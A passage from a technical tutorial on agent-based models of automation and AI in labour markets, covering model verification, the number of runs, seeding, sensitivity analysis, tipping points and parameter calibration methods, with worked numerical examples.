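Each row adds up to zero because every payment has a payer and a recipient, so the last row does too. If the foreign owner ends the period with 13 more, everyone else together must have 13 less, by spending savings or going into debt. Any other result would mean the program has a bug. Wossnig's program also tracks who owns the country's capital, and its tests confirm in each period that money balances add up to zero and that everyone's net worth adds up to the value of the capital stock.

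To complete the accounts, the modeller has to decide what the foreign owner does with its income. In Wossnig's basic version, the owner can use it only to buy assets in the host country, and so ends up with about 70% of the capital stock. A 15% tax on the income from robots lowers this share only to 64%, because most of the lasting profit comes from AI. A 10% levy on the value AI produces lowers it to 51%.

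The 70% results from a closure, as Wossnig stresses. If the foreign owner takes all its income out of the country as goods, it ends up with none of the capital, but less is invested at home and output falls to roughly 70% of what it would otherwise be. Reporting both extremes, as Wossnig does, is much more informative than picking one. The size of the licence fee is also assumed, and AI companies may never earn such a margin if competition drives prices down.

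### What output at potential rules out

An economy in recession can be stock-flow consistent, meaning that its accounts balance, so a model still needs a rule for how much firms produce. Wossnig sets output at potential, the amount the economy can produce with its workers, machines and technology. Investment then equals whatever output households and the government don't buy.

In Wossnig's model, households spend 85% of income from work but only 35% of income from capital. If automation moves 10 units of income from wages to profits, consumption falls by 5. Under the model's closure, investment automatically rises by 5, so firms sell as much as before. In the economy at the start of this section, or in a Keynes+Schumpeter model, the same fall in consumption would lead to layoffs, which would reduce consumption further.

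The model can therefore show how automation changes the distribution of income and wealth, but it can't produce a recession caused by displaced workers spending less, which Wossnig acknowledges is arguably what people fear most. It also leaves out banks, inflation, interest-rate policy and financial crises. Unemployment benefits can redistribute income in this model but can't prevent a collapse in firms' sales, which is their role in the model of Dosi and colleagues.

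Wossnig's model sets even unemployment by an accounting rule. If automation cuts the wage bill of 100 workers from 100 to 80 and all of them keep their jobs, each earns 0.8. The model instead counts a chosen fraction of the displaced labour as unemployed people and divides the same wage bill among everyone else. Here the displaced labour equals 20 workers, so with a fraction of 30%, 6 people become unemployed and the other 94 earn 0.85 each. Output is the same either way, and the state pays the unemployed a benefit.

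When this fraction is moderate and new tasks replace about half of the automated ones, unemployment settles between 10% and 20%. Unemployment approaches half the workforce if the fraction is high and no new tasks appear. Wossnig varied the fraction from 10% to 50%, and unemployment changed by more than 20 percentage points, more than for any other parameter. This parameter also has the least evidence behind it. Wossnig's unemployment rate mostly reflects the value chosen for the fraction, whereas in Fofanah's model it results from decisions to hire and dismiss workers. Automation in Wossnig's model also follows a preset curve, so wages and unemployment cannot slow it.

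## Running the model and finding what produces the result

Two simulations can produce similar unemployment charts even if the rate results from firms' decisions in one and was largely set in advance by the modeller in the other. To find out what produces a result, a modeller has to check that the program works, then run it many times, often with part of it changed.

### Checking the program

Verification starts with cases whose answers are known. With no vacancies, nobody should find a job, and a technology that no firm adopts should not change any number in the simulation. Some models, like the occupational mobility model, also have a simplified version that the modeller can solve on paper and compare with the program's output. Other checks, such as accounting identities, apply in every period. Wossnig's program passes 142 automated tests, which include these identities, and a run without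 automation stays at its starting equilibrium.

A model's accounts can balance even when its rules are wrong. If a programmer accidentally makes firms hire when sales fall, every wage still has a payer and a recipient. The best protection against such errors is to have someone else write a second program from the published description, because two people rarely make the same mistake.

### The start-up phase

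A simulation's early results reflect its starting conditions, such as everyone being employed or all firms being the same size. A modeller studying the long run should discard these results. To study how a labour market responds to a new technology, the modeller should let the model settle before introducing the technology, then keep all the results from that point on. In Fofanah's main setting, unemployment rises most just after AI enters, so cutting those periods would leave out the largest rise.

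The end of the start-up phase is hard to identify. Modellers commonly use Welch's method, in which they average many runs, plot the result and pick the point where the line seems to flatten. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) give an example of a wrong guess in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*. Kets and colleagues had simulated 100,000 rounds of betting on an event by three traders who disagreed about its probability. They discarded the first 90,000 rounds as the start-up phase and found settings in which all three traders kept some of the wealth. Bottazzi and Giachini later proved that at most two can do so in the long run, so at least one trader's wealth was still shrinking towards zero when the simulation stopped.

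Running a model until it settles is not always useful. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) found that even a stable version of their simulated economy took about 200 steps to settle. If a step is a quarter, that is 50 years, and real firms are unlikely to follow the same rules for that long. Gualdi and colleagues conclude that the steady state of such a model may have little to do with the real economy, which could be in permanent transition.

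### How many runs

For n runs with different seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the average result is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the result across runs and t is about 2 (2.05 for 30 runs). Fofanah's 30 pairs of runs gave an average rise in unemployment of 4.1 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 4.6. Half the width of the interval is 0.55, so s must be 0.55 × √30 / 2.05, or about 1.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs, about 120, because precision improves only with the square root of n.

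The confidence interval describes the average, and single runs vary far more. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one pair in twenty would show a rise below about 1.1 points or above about 7.1. Kets and colleagues confused these two ranges when testing whether the market price matches the true probability of the event. They used the range that held the middle 90% of their 1,000 run averages as a confidence interval, and it was wide enough to support a match. Vandin and colleagues calculated the interval for the average, which was much narrower and contradicted the claim.

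Too few runs can also hide an effect. When demand is very elastic, Fofanah's estimate is 0.3 points with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.07. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 would take (2.8 × 1.07 / 0.3)², or about 100 pairs of runs, so Fofanah's 30 pairs are weak evidence that AI has no effect at that elasticity. Vandin and colleagues cite a review by Secchi and Seri of 55 agent-based models in good management journals. Most fell short of acceptable statistical quality, mainly because their builders had run them too few times.

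It is better to choose the precision first and let it determine the number of runs. Vandin and colleagues' software, MultiVeStA, adds runs until the confidence interval is narrower than a width the user sets. They applied it to a large macroeconomic model that includes banks, which Caiani and colleagues had run 100 times. Estimating unemployment and bankruptcies to the chosen precision took up to 378 runs, depending on the period. Spreading the runs over 20 processor cores cut the computing time from 15 days to about 16 hours.

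More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the random draws. If wages in the real market would fall but the model holds them fixed, 12,000 runs will estimate the model's result very precisely, but the error from fixing wages will remain.

### Comparing scenarios seed by seed

Modellers usually want to compare two scenarios, such as a labour market with and without a new technology. Using the same seeds for both removes much of the noise, because an unlucky draw then affects both scenarios. Suppose unemployment varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points in each scenario. With unrelated seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If runs that share a seed have a correlation of 0.875, that standard deviation falls to 1.5 points, and the modeller needs only an eighth as many runs for the same precision.

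A shared seed does not guarantee that correlation, because most programs take all their random numbers from a single stream, so one additional draw shifts every later one, as *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains. Suppose the stream begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.48, and a worker loses their job if their number is below 0.05. Without AI, the second worker loses their job. If an AI system uses the first number to pick a firm, the first worker draws 0.03 and loses their job, while the second draws 0.48 and keeps theirs. AI appears to have eliminated one worker's job and saved another's, but only because the workers drew different numbers.

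Modellers can fix this by calculating each random number from the seed, the worker, the period and the type of event, so that each worker gets the same random draws in both scenarios. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues tested a method of this kind on health models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). In some applications, the method reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. It also lets a modeller follow one individual through both scenarios and see what the intervention changed for them.

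A paired comparison has to use the same list of seeds, say 1 to 30, in every scenario. *Enhancing Computational Efficiency in NetLogo* (2026) recommends using each run's number as its seed, which makes every run different and reproducible. But NetLogo's experiment tool numbers runs continuously across scenarios, so this method gives no two scenarios the same seed. The modeller can check the seeding by running a scenario in which the technology is present but has no effect. The paired difference should then be exactly zero for every seed.

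### When the average describes no run

A model is path-dependent if early chance events can settle the outcome, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. A single run of such a model makes the winner look inevitable, and averaging over many runs hides the fact that each run had a winner.

Averaging across runs also hides events that happen at different times in different runs. Suppose each run has one recession of ten periods, at a random date within 100 periods, with 20% unemployment during the recession and 5% otherwise. The average over many runs is a flat 6.5%, a rate that occurs in no run. A reader who saw only this average would think the model has no recessions.

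*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online technology forum, also treats variation between runs as something a model has to describe rather than average away. For a path-dependent model, it is therefore more useful to report the share of runs that end in each state and to show several individual runs beside the average. Vandin and colleagues' software also helps to detect path dependence by comparing the average over time in one very long run with the average over many separate runs. If the two differ, the model probably has more than one long-run state, and a single steady-state figure would be misleading.

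### Is the result emergent or built in?

The most direct way to test what produces an emergent result is to switch off one mechanism at a time, since the result should change when the interaction behind it is removed. When Fofanah fixed the number of positions, the large rise in unemployment followed almost directly from that assumption, because each AI system that fills a position takes it from a person. The much smaller rise in the main setting depends on how firms respond to lower costs, so comparing the two settings shows the effect of firms expanding.

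In a model with a network, the modeller can replace the real network with a complete one, in which every agent can reach every other. In the occupational mobility model, removing the limits on mobility lowers unemployment even before automation, so the useful comparison is how much automation raises unemployment with and without those limits. A complete network changes both the number of links and which occupations they connect. Rewiring the links at random while keeping their number the same separates the two effects.

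Shuffling the shock across occupations tests whether it matters which ones are hit. Suppose there are four occupations of 100 workers each, and workers can move between A and B and between C and D, but not between the pairs. If A and B each lose 20 jobs while C and D each gain 20, 40 people are stranded. Two losses and two gains can be assigned to the four occupations in six ways. Four of these link each shrinking occupation to a growing one and strand nobody, while the other two strand 40 people, so the average is about 13. Total losses are the same in all six, so the difference between 40 and 13 comes from which occupations lose jobs.

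In a real economy, occupations differ in size, so moving a large percentage loss from librarians to shop assistants would change the total number of jobs lost. The modeller should therefore shuffle among occupations of similar size or rescale the shock after each shuffle. The test also needs many shuffles, because a single one might resemble the real pattern by chance.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the results depend on each parameter. The simplest way is to change one parameter at a time and leave the others at their standard values. This takes few model runs and is easy to explain, but it can miss interactions. For example, unemployment in a model might fall by 2 points if there is both a retraining programme and a supply of new vacancies, but not change if either is missing. A modeller who starts with neither and tests each one separately would see no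 effect and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid this by varying all parameters together and dividing up the variance of the results. The first-order index of a parameter is

S₁ = variance of the average result for each value of the parameter / total variance

In the example, the four combinations lower unemployment by 0, 0, 0 and 2 points, with a variance of 0.75. The average fall is 0 without retraining and 1 with it, which has a variance of 0.25. Retraining therefore has a first-order index of one-third, and so do vacancies. The remaining third is their interaction. The total-effect index adds a parameter's interactions to its own effect, so with three parameters, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) sets out, it is

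S_T1 = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃

Retraining and vacancies each have a total index of two-thirds. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

In Fofanah's experiments, the cost of AI interacts with the number of applications each AI system sends per period. The figures are rises in unemployment, in percentage points.

| Cost of AI, as a share of the wage | 1 application | 10 applications |
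|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 8.5 | 9.2 |

More applications reduce displacement when AI is cheap and increase it when AI costs as much as a person. When AI is cheap, faster hiring places AI systems in new positions, and dismissals fall from 40 to 20 per run. If the four cases are equally likely, cost alone accounts for 91% of the variance, applications alone for 1% and the interaction for 8%. Someone who looked only at first-order indices would drop the number of applications from the analysis, although its total index is about 9%.

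Sobol analysis takes N × (d + 2) model evaluations for d parameters, with N in the hundreds or thousands, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025). With eight parameters and an N of 1,000, that is 10,000 evaluations, or 300,000 runs if each evaluation averages results from 30 random seeds. Automatic differentiation needs less computation. It calculates the slope of the output with respect to each parameter, but these slopes describe the model only near one parameter setting.

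Wossnig used an N of only 64, which took about 1,150 runs with eight parameters. For wealth inequality, the spread in households' returns on wealth had a total index of about 0.61, far above any other parameter. The indices for tax avoidance and capital flight were 0.05 to 0.06, but about 0.13 in an independent analysis of the same size. Some first-order indices were slightly negative. A share of variance can't be negative, so these values indicate too few runs. The large index is safe to use, but the small ones are known only to within roughly a factor of two, as Wossnig acknowledges.

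All these shares depend on the ranges the modeller chose for the parameters. A parameter varied only between 0.49 and 0.51 will look unimportant even if the model would collapse at 0.4.

### Twelve parameters of the Keynes+Schumpeter model

Blando and colleagues examined the Keynes+Schumpeter model with banks using MultiVeStA, a tool for statistical model checking. The user specifies a quantity to estimate, such as the expected unemployment rate in period 101, and the precision required. The software then runs the model repeatedly until the estimate is that precise. Blando and colleagues estimated unemployment, growth and one firm's market share at 50 dates after a start-up phase of 100 periods. They required confidence intervals with half-widths of 0.5 percentage points for unemployment and 0.3 for growth.

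The study varied twelve parameters one at a time, comparing six values of each, which gives 15 pairs per parameter. For the strictness of bank lending requirements, all 15 pairs differed significantly in unemployment at the last date, and stricter requirements raised unemployment and lowered growth. The parameter for how strongly firms favour the forecasting rule that has recently worked best produced at most one significant pair, and about one in 15 would be expected by chance at the 5% level. The average number of runs needed ranged from about 1,450 to 14,000, depending on the parameter and the quantity. Using 100 runs throughout would have given much less precise answers for some parameters than for others.

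Higher taxes steadily raised unemployment in these experiments, whereas in the 2010 version of the model taxes and benefits together prevented a collapse. The model versions differ, but so do the experiments, because Dosi and colleagues raised taxes and benefits together while Blando and colleagues changed only the tax rate. Changing one parameter at a time cannot show what a combined policy would do, and Blando and colleagues list missing interactions as a limitation. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026), which applies the same software to a model of economic growth, concludes that varying many parameters together would require more selective experiments.

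### Tipping points

Sensitivity analysis works best when results change gradually, but Gualdi and colleagues found an abrupt change in an existing simulated economy in which firms borrow to pay wages. Unemployment stayed low as the base interest rate rose, until at about 2.1% the economy collapsed and almost everyone lost their job. Expensive loans kept firms from hiring but not from firing, and the researchers suspected that this asymmetry caused the collapse. They built a much simpler model with no banking sector and with the asymmetry as a parameter, and its economy also collapsed.

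In the simple model, a firm that could sell more than it produces closes a fraction η₊ of the gap by hiring. A firm with unsold goods closes a fraction η₋ of the gap by firing. What matters is the ratio

R = η₊ / η₋

Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and customers move 10 workers' worth of demand from one to the other. If η₊ is 0.3 and η₋ is 0.5, one firm hires 3 people and the other fires 5. Two fewer people earn wages, so total demand falls, and the next shift in demand starts from a lower level. If this repeats often enough, everyone becomes unemployed. With the two values swapped, the firms hire 5 and fire 3, and employment grows until everyone has a job. In the simulations, R = 5/3 led to full employment and R = 3/5 to full unemployment.

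The team also derived an approximate formula for the boundary:

R_c ≈ 1 − γ × (2 + β)² / (2 × (1 + β))

Here γ is the largest price change a firm makes in one step, and β measures how sensitive customers are to price. The boundary is below 1 because price changes in the model add slightly to demand, and it is 0.73 when γ is 0.1 and β is 2. By this formula, an economy with R at 0.75 keeps its jobs and one with R at 0.70 eventually loses them all, although its hiring rate relative to firing is only 7% lower. An analysis that varied R between 1 and 2 would find that it has almost no effect.

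The boundary barely moved when the team changed the number of firms, and it remained when they let wages adjust. Limiting firms' debt produced a new pattern at intermediate limits, where unemployment is close to zero most of the time but rises sharply at nearly regular intervals. These crises occur without any rule that specifies them. Firms tend to employ too many people, build up losses together and reach the debt limit at about the same time. Their bankruptcies reduce households' savings, which lowers demand and bankrupts more firms. When the team raised the debt limit during each crisis, as a central bank might, the peaks became lower but the crises more frequent.

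Total unemployment is an unrealistic prediction because the simple model has no government, and real firms and authorities would change their behaviour long before it happened. Gualdi and colleagues make claims only about the models. The finding is still a warning for anyone modelling automation, because a technology that lets firms shed staff more quickly than they can recruit them could push a simulated economy over such a boundary. Runs near the boundary also fluctuate more and take much longer to settle, so modellers may need more runs there than elsewhere.

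### When the parameters are deeply uncertain

Nobody knows how strongly demand will respond to cheaper services or what AI will cost relative to a worker in ten years, and an average over guesses would depend mostly on the guesses. In *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, Bouchaud (2024) recommends mapping the regions of parameter values that produce different kinds of outcome before calibrating anything, as physicists map the conditions under which water is ice, liquid or steam. There are usually far fewer regions than parameters. A modeller can then ask which region the real economy is likely to be in and how close it is to the boundary with another.

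Searching for these regions is easier because most combinations of parameters hardly affect the results. Physicists call a combination stiff if a small change in it alters the results a lot, and sloppy if even a large change does little. In Gualdi and colleagues' model, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed is stiff, while their overall level is sloppy, since doubling both mainly changes how fast things happen. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021) reports that changing the stiff combinations in this model leads towards nearby boundaries between regions, and describes an algorithm that uses this to find new regions.

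Modellers can then compare policies region by region. Fofanah's results let them do this for a rule that makes dismissals too expensive for firms. The table shows how many fewer people have jobs after AI enters. The rule makes no difference in the last two cases because firms dismiss nobody even without it.

| Demand elasticity | Cost of AI, as a share of the wage | Jobs lost, standard firing cost | Jobs lost, dismissals too expensive |
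|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

The rule never makes things worse in these cases, and it helps only when AI is much cheaper than people. This ranking holds even though the number of jobs lost varies more than twofold. But firms in Fofanah's model ignore firing costs when they decide whether to open a position. Real employers may hire less if they cannot easily dismiss people. The model cannot produce that harm, so part of the ranking is built in. A modeller should add this response and check whether the ranking still holds before recommending the rule.

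How taxes rank can also depend on the goal and the region. Wossnig compared taxes in a country that pays licence fees to a foreign AI owner. A 10% levy on the value AI produces improved public finances more than any other single tax, while a 30% tax on the licence fees, with the revenue paid out to residents, did most to reduce inequality and foreign ownership. The ranking held when Wossnig varied the size of the licence fee. It does not apply to a country whose residents own the AI, where an ordinary wealth tax reaches the profits.

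Near a boundary, strengthening a helpful policy can do harm. Bouchaud reports that in a later version of Gualdi and colleagues' model, a central bank stabilises the economy if it adjusts interest rates moderately, but causes periods of high unemployment if it reacts too strongly. The effect is worse the closer the economy is to a boundary.

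## Estimating the model's parameters from data

After mapping the regions of possible outcomes, a modeller needs parameter values to find out which one the real economy is in. Some values come straight from records. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) took the tax rates in its macroeconomic model from World Bank data. But no dataset lists how strongly firms react to a shortage of staff, so modellers have to infer such parameters from their effects. In most studies they have adjusted the values by hand until the model reproduced a few stylised facts, according to *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019).

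Statisticians would normally use the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameters produces exactly the observed data. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the likelihood of seven heads in ten tosses is 120 × p⁷ × (1 − p)³, which is highest at p = 0.7. Nobody can write down such a formula for most agent-based models, because many different individual histories lead to the same total. If 1,000 workers are each either employed or unemployed in each of 12 months, there are 2^12,000 possible histories, and the likelihood of an unemployment series is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that produce it.

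Counting how often the simulation matches the data doesn't work either. If a run had a one-in-ten chance of matching the unemployment rate to the nearest tenth of a point in any month, independently of other months, it would match 24 months in a row once in 10^24 runs. Alfarano, Lux and Wagner derived likelihoods for some very simple models of financial markets, but for larger models, modellers need methods that only require running the model and comparing its output with the data.

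### The method of simulated moments

Simulated minimum distance is the general name for choosing the parameter values that bring simulated data as close as possible to real data. Its best-known version, the method of simulated moments, measures closeness with a few summary statistics, called moments:

1. Choose the moments, such as average unemployment and its variance, and calculate them from the real data.
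2. Pick candidate parameter values, run the model with R different seeds and average the same moments over the runs.
3. Calculate the loss, a single number for the gap between the two sets of moments.
4. Repeat with other candidates and keep the one with the smallest loss.

If g is the list of moments from the data and ĝ(θ) the list simulated with parameters θ, the loss is

loss(θ) = (g − ĝ(θ))′ W (g − ĝ(θ))

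where W is a matrix of weights and the mark ′ turns the column of gaps into a row, so that the result is a single number.

The chosen moments may not be enough to determine the parameters. In the formula for the unemployment rate, u = s / (s + f), a job-loss rate s of 0.01 and a job-finding rate f of 0.19 give 5% unemployment, as does any other pair in which f is 19 times s, such as 0.02 and 0.38. The parameters are then not identified, meaning that many different values are compatible with the chosen data, a problem related to equifinality. Adding the employment rate as a second moment doesn't help, because it is always one minus the unemployment rate.

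Average unemployment duration, 1/f, does distinguish the two pairs. It is 5.3 months for the first and 2.6 months for the second. A modeller who matched only the unemployment rate could choose either pair, but they give different predictions under new conditions. If a technology raises the monthly job-loss rate by one percentage point, unemployment rises to 9.5% with the first pair but only to 7.3% with the second.

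A parameter that hardly affects the chosen moments can't be estimated from them. In the occupational mobility model, for example, the speed at which occupations adjust to their target had little effect on the results, so fitting the model to those results would have left that speed almost undetermined.

### Weights and simulation noise

The weights determine how much each moment counts. Suppose the data show 5% unemployment with a standard error of 0.1 points, and an average duration of 2.6 months with a standard error of 0.2 months. One candidate set of parameters misses unemployment by 0.2 points, another misses duration by 0.4 months, and both match the other moment. Without weights, their squared losses are 0.04 and 0.16, so the first looks better. If the modeller measured duration in weeks, the second loss would be 3.0. Dividing each gap by its standard error before squaring removes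 this dependence on units and gives both candidates a loss of 4.

Moments also tend to move together, so modellers usually set W to the inverse of the moments' covariance matrix, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. This fails when two moments are nearly duplicates, such as average duration and the share of people unemployed for over six months. If the model overshoots one by a standard error and undershoots the other by a standard error, the loss is 200 when their correlation is 0.99 and 100 when it is 0.98. A tiny error in the estimated correlation can change which candidate has the lowest loss, and if two moments are exact duplicates the matrix has no inverse. The simplest remedy is to drop one of them.

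Simulated moments also vary from run to run. If each run is as long as the real series, averaging over R runs means this variation multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1 + 1/R. A single run therefore makes the standard errors 41% larger, and ten runs make them 5% larger. Using the same random seeds for every candidate set of parameter values keeps the loss from changing between neighbouring candidates just because the random draws differ.

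However, a search favours candidates that were lucky on the seeds it used. If 100 candidates all had a true loss of 1.5, measured with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best would appear to have a loss of about 1.0. *Economic World Model* (2026) measures this effect in a simulated economy fitted to the years 2015 to 2019. The search used three runs per candidate and reduced the loss by 45% on those runs, compared with the starting parameters, but by 33% on five new runs covering the same years. On later years, a harder test, the reduction was 17%. Modellers should therefore report the fit on seeds that the search did not use.

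Other versions of simulated minimum distance don't require the modeller to choose moments. Indirect inference fits a simple statistical model, such as a regression of vacancies on unemployment, to both the real and the simulated data and compares the coefficients, so the modeller has to choose the statistical model instead. Newer measures compare how often short patterns occur in the two series, or test how well a predictor built from simulated data forecasts each next value in the real series.

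### Approximate Bayesian computation

All these methods return a single best set of values, even if thousands of others fit almost as well. Bayesian methods return a distribution instead. The modeller starts with a prior, which states how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Approximate Bayesian computation estimates the parameters without the likelihood, which is unavailable. The program repeatedly draws parameter values from the prior, runs the model and keeps the values if the simulated moments fall within a set tolerance of those in the real data. The distribution of the kept values approximates the posterior.

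If the prior in the unemployment example is uniform from 0 to 5% for the job-loss rate and from 0 to 50% for the finding rate, about 5.5% of draws give unemployment within half a percentage point of 5%. The job-loss rates in those draws run from almost zero to 2.9%, which shows that unemployment alone does not identify the parameters. If draws must also give a duration within a quarter of a month of 2.63 months, only 1.2% of all draws qualify, and their job-loss rates lie between 1.6% and 2.4%.

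The method discards most of its runs, and this example, with only two parameters and two moments, takes about 80,000 simulations to collect 1,000 accepted draws. Halving both tolerances would roughly quadruple the number of simulations. The modeller still has to choose the moments.

Grazzini, Richiardi and Tsionas proposed a Bayesian method that uses the data themselves instead of moments. It pools the values from many simulated runs into a smooth distribution and calculates how probable each real observation is under that distribution. Multiplying these probabilities gives an approximate likelihood. The method treats observations as independent, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 7% gets the same likelihood as a fall from 7% to 4%.

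### Platt's comparison

Platt tested this Bayesian method against three versions of simulated minimum distance. The test used artificial data from models with known parameters, 1,000 observations each, and measured how far each method's estimates were from the true values. Real data would not have shown which method was most accurate, because nobody knows the true parameters and every model is partly wrong. The minimum-distance methods used 250 simulation runs per candidate set of parameter values, and the Bayesian method used 100.

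The table gives the distance between estimated and true parameters, so lower is better. Platt searched for each minimum with two algorithms, and the table shows the better result. The first three are standard statistical models. In the fourth, by Brock and Hommes, traders switch between forecasting rules depending on which has recently been profitable.

| Model | Parameters estimated | Simulated moments | Pattern frequencies | Next-value prediction | Bayesian |
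|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoregression | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 2 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Same model | 5 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Random walk with a break: date of the break | 1 | 41 | 346 | 125 | 32 |
| Same model: volatility before and after | 2 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Brock–Hommes market | 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
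| Brock–Hommes market | 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The Bayesian method came first in five of the seven tests and was never far off. Each test used one artificial dataset, so a narrow win such as 0.15 against 0.16 means little, but the other methods' large errors are informative. For the random walk, the method of simulated moments estimated both volatilities at 1, the upper limit of the search, when the true values were 0.1 and 0.2. Moments calculated over the whole series mix the periods before and after the break. The same problem can arise when fitting a labour market model to data that span the arrival of a new technology.

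Adding a constant to the whole series does not change its pattern frequencies, so this method estimated a constant of 1 where the true value was 0. In a labour market, it could not distinguish unemployment that fluctuates around 5% from the same fluctuations around 15%. Its one good result for the random walk was luck, because the loss was almost equal across a large region that included the true values. The other search algorithm ended far from those values, with an error of 0.79.

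Platt then applied the Bayesian method to a model of the UK housing market with roughly 100 parameters. The method recovered four of them reasonably well. When Platt estimated 19 at once, 11 estimates missed the true value by no more than 15% of the width of the range searched, and five of the other eight missed by over 35%. Always guessing the middle of the range would get about six of the 19 within 15%, if the true values were spread evenly, so the method clearly did better than guessing, but only by about five parameters. Platt used only one of the model's outputs, the house price index, and using more of them might have improved the estimates.

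An estimate's distance from the true parameter values can also mislead, as Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*. Suppose the true job-loss and job-finding rates are 0.02 and 0.38, which imply 5% unemployment. An estimate of 0.04 and 0.38 is nine times closer to the true rates than an estimate of 0.01 and 0.19, but it implies 9.5% unemployment, while the more distant estimate implies the correct 5%. Dyer and colleagues therefore compare whole posterior distributions.

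### Training a network on simulated runs

Platt's Bayesian method needs new simulations for every parameter setting it evaluates. Each test on a small model used 20,000 settings with 100 runs per setting, or two million runs in total. The two methods that Dyer and colleagues recommend run all their simulations first, then train a neural network on the results.

In neural posterior estimation, the modeller draws sets of parameter values from the prior, runs the model with each set and records the output. A neural network then learns from these pairs of parameters and output to turn an output into a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. Dyer and colleagues use a normalising flow, a network that transforms a simple bell curve into the required distribution. The modeller then feeds the real data into the trained network to get the posterior.

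Neural density-ratio estimation turns the task into a guessing game. Half of the training examples pair an output with the parameters that produced it, and the other half pair it with parameters from a different run. The network estimates the probability d that a pair is genuine. The posterior then follows from

posterior = d / (1 − d) × prior

If d = 0.8 for the real data paired with a job-finding rate of 0.38, that rate is four times as plausible as it was before seeing the data. If d = 0.2 for another rate, that rate is a quarter as plausible as it was before.

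Either network can also learn its own summary of the data, so the modeller does not have to choose moments. A network trained on draws from the whole prior can analyse a new dataset without further simulation. The modeller can instead train the network in rounds, drawing each round's parameters from the latest posterior. This concentrates the runs on plausible values, but the network then works only for that dataset.

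Dyer and colleagues tested both methods on simple models whose exact likelihood is available, so they had a nearly exact posterior as a benchmark. They used two versions of the Brock–Hommes market with four unknown parameters, and a model of three related price series with three unknown parameters. The table shows the distance from the benchmark when the methods used learned summaries, and the number of simulations.

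| Test | Earlier Bayesian method | Neural posterior | Neural density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock–Hommes, first version | 0.69 (150,000 runs) | 0.48 (10,000) | 0.24 (10,000) |
| Brock–Hommes, second version | 0.30 (150,000 runs) | 0.15 (10,000) | 0.16 (10,000) |
| Three price series | 0.36 (1,000,000 runs) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.11 (1,000) |

The reduction in runs is large and consistent, but learned summaries were not always better. When ten hand-picked statistics replaced them, neural posterior estimation improved to 0.34 in the first version but worsened to 0.31 in the second, no better than the earlier method. The models are also tiny, with series of only 100 steps, so the results show much more about the methods' efficiency than about how well they would work for a large labour market.

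Modellers can check a trained network with simulation-based calibration, even when the exact posterior is unknown. They repeatedly draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them and use the network to draw, say, 99 values from the posterior. If the network is right, the true value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked among these draws. If it ranks near the bottom or top too often, the posteriors are too narrow. Dyer and colleagues ran 5,000 repetitions on another market model and found a slight bias in one of three parameters. With the earlier method, 1,000 repetitions could easily take 100 million simulations.

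This check assumes that the data come from the model, which is never true of real data. A network given data unlike its training data can return a confident but wrong posterior. A trained network also becomes less accurate when the modeller changes the simulation, for instance by adding a hiring rule. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, retrained existing networks with a small number of runs from the changed model. This worked in their tests, but none of the four updating methods was consistently the most accurate.

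*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* applies neural estimation to the occupational mobility model.

### Cheap stand-ins for the simulator

When each run takes minutes or hours, even 10,000 runs are too many, so modellers can use a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the simulation's output, or its loss, from the parameters. They run the simulation at a few hundred well-spread settings, fit the surrogate, use it to find promising values, run the simulation at those values and refit the surrogate. One of Platt's two search algorithms worked this way. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines surrogates with genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the best ones so far, and with particle swarms, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best values found.

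Surrogates are least reliable near tipping points. In Gualdi and colleagues' model, for example, the economy collapses when the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed falls below about 0.73. A surrogate that interpolates in a straight line between runs at 0.6 and 0.9 would predict about 50% unemployment at 0.75, where the simulation gives a figure close to zero. A calibration that relied on this surrogate could settle on parameter values at which the simulated economy collapses, so the modeller should always run the simulation itself at the final values.

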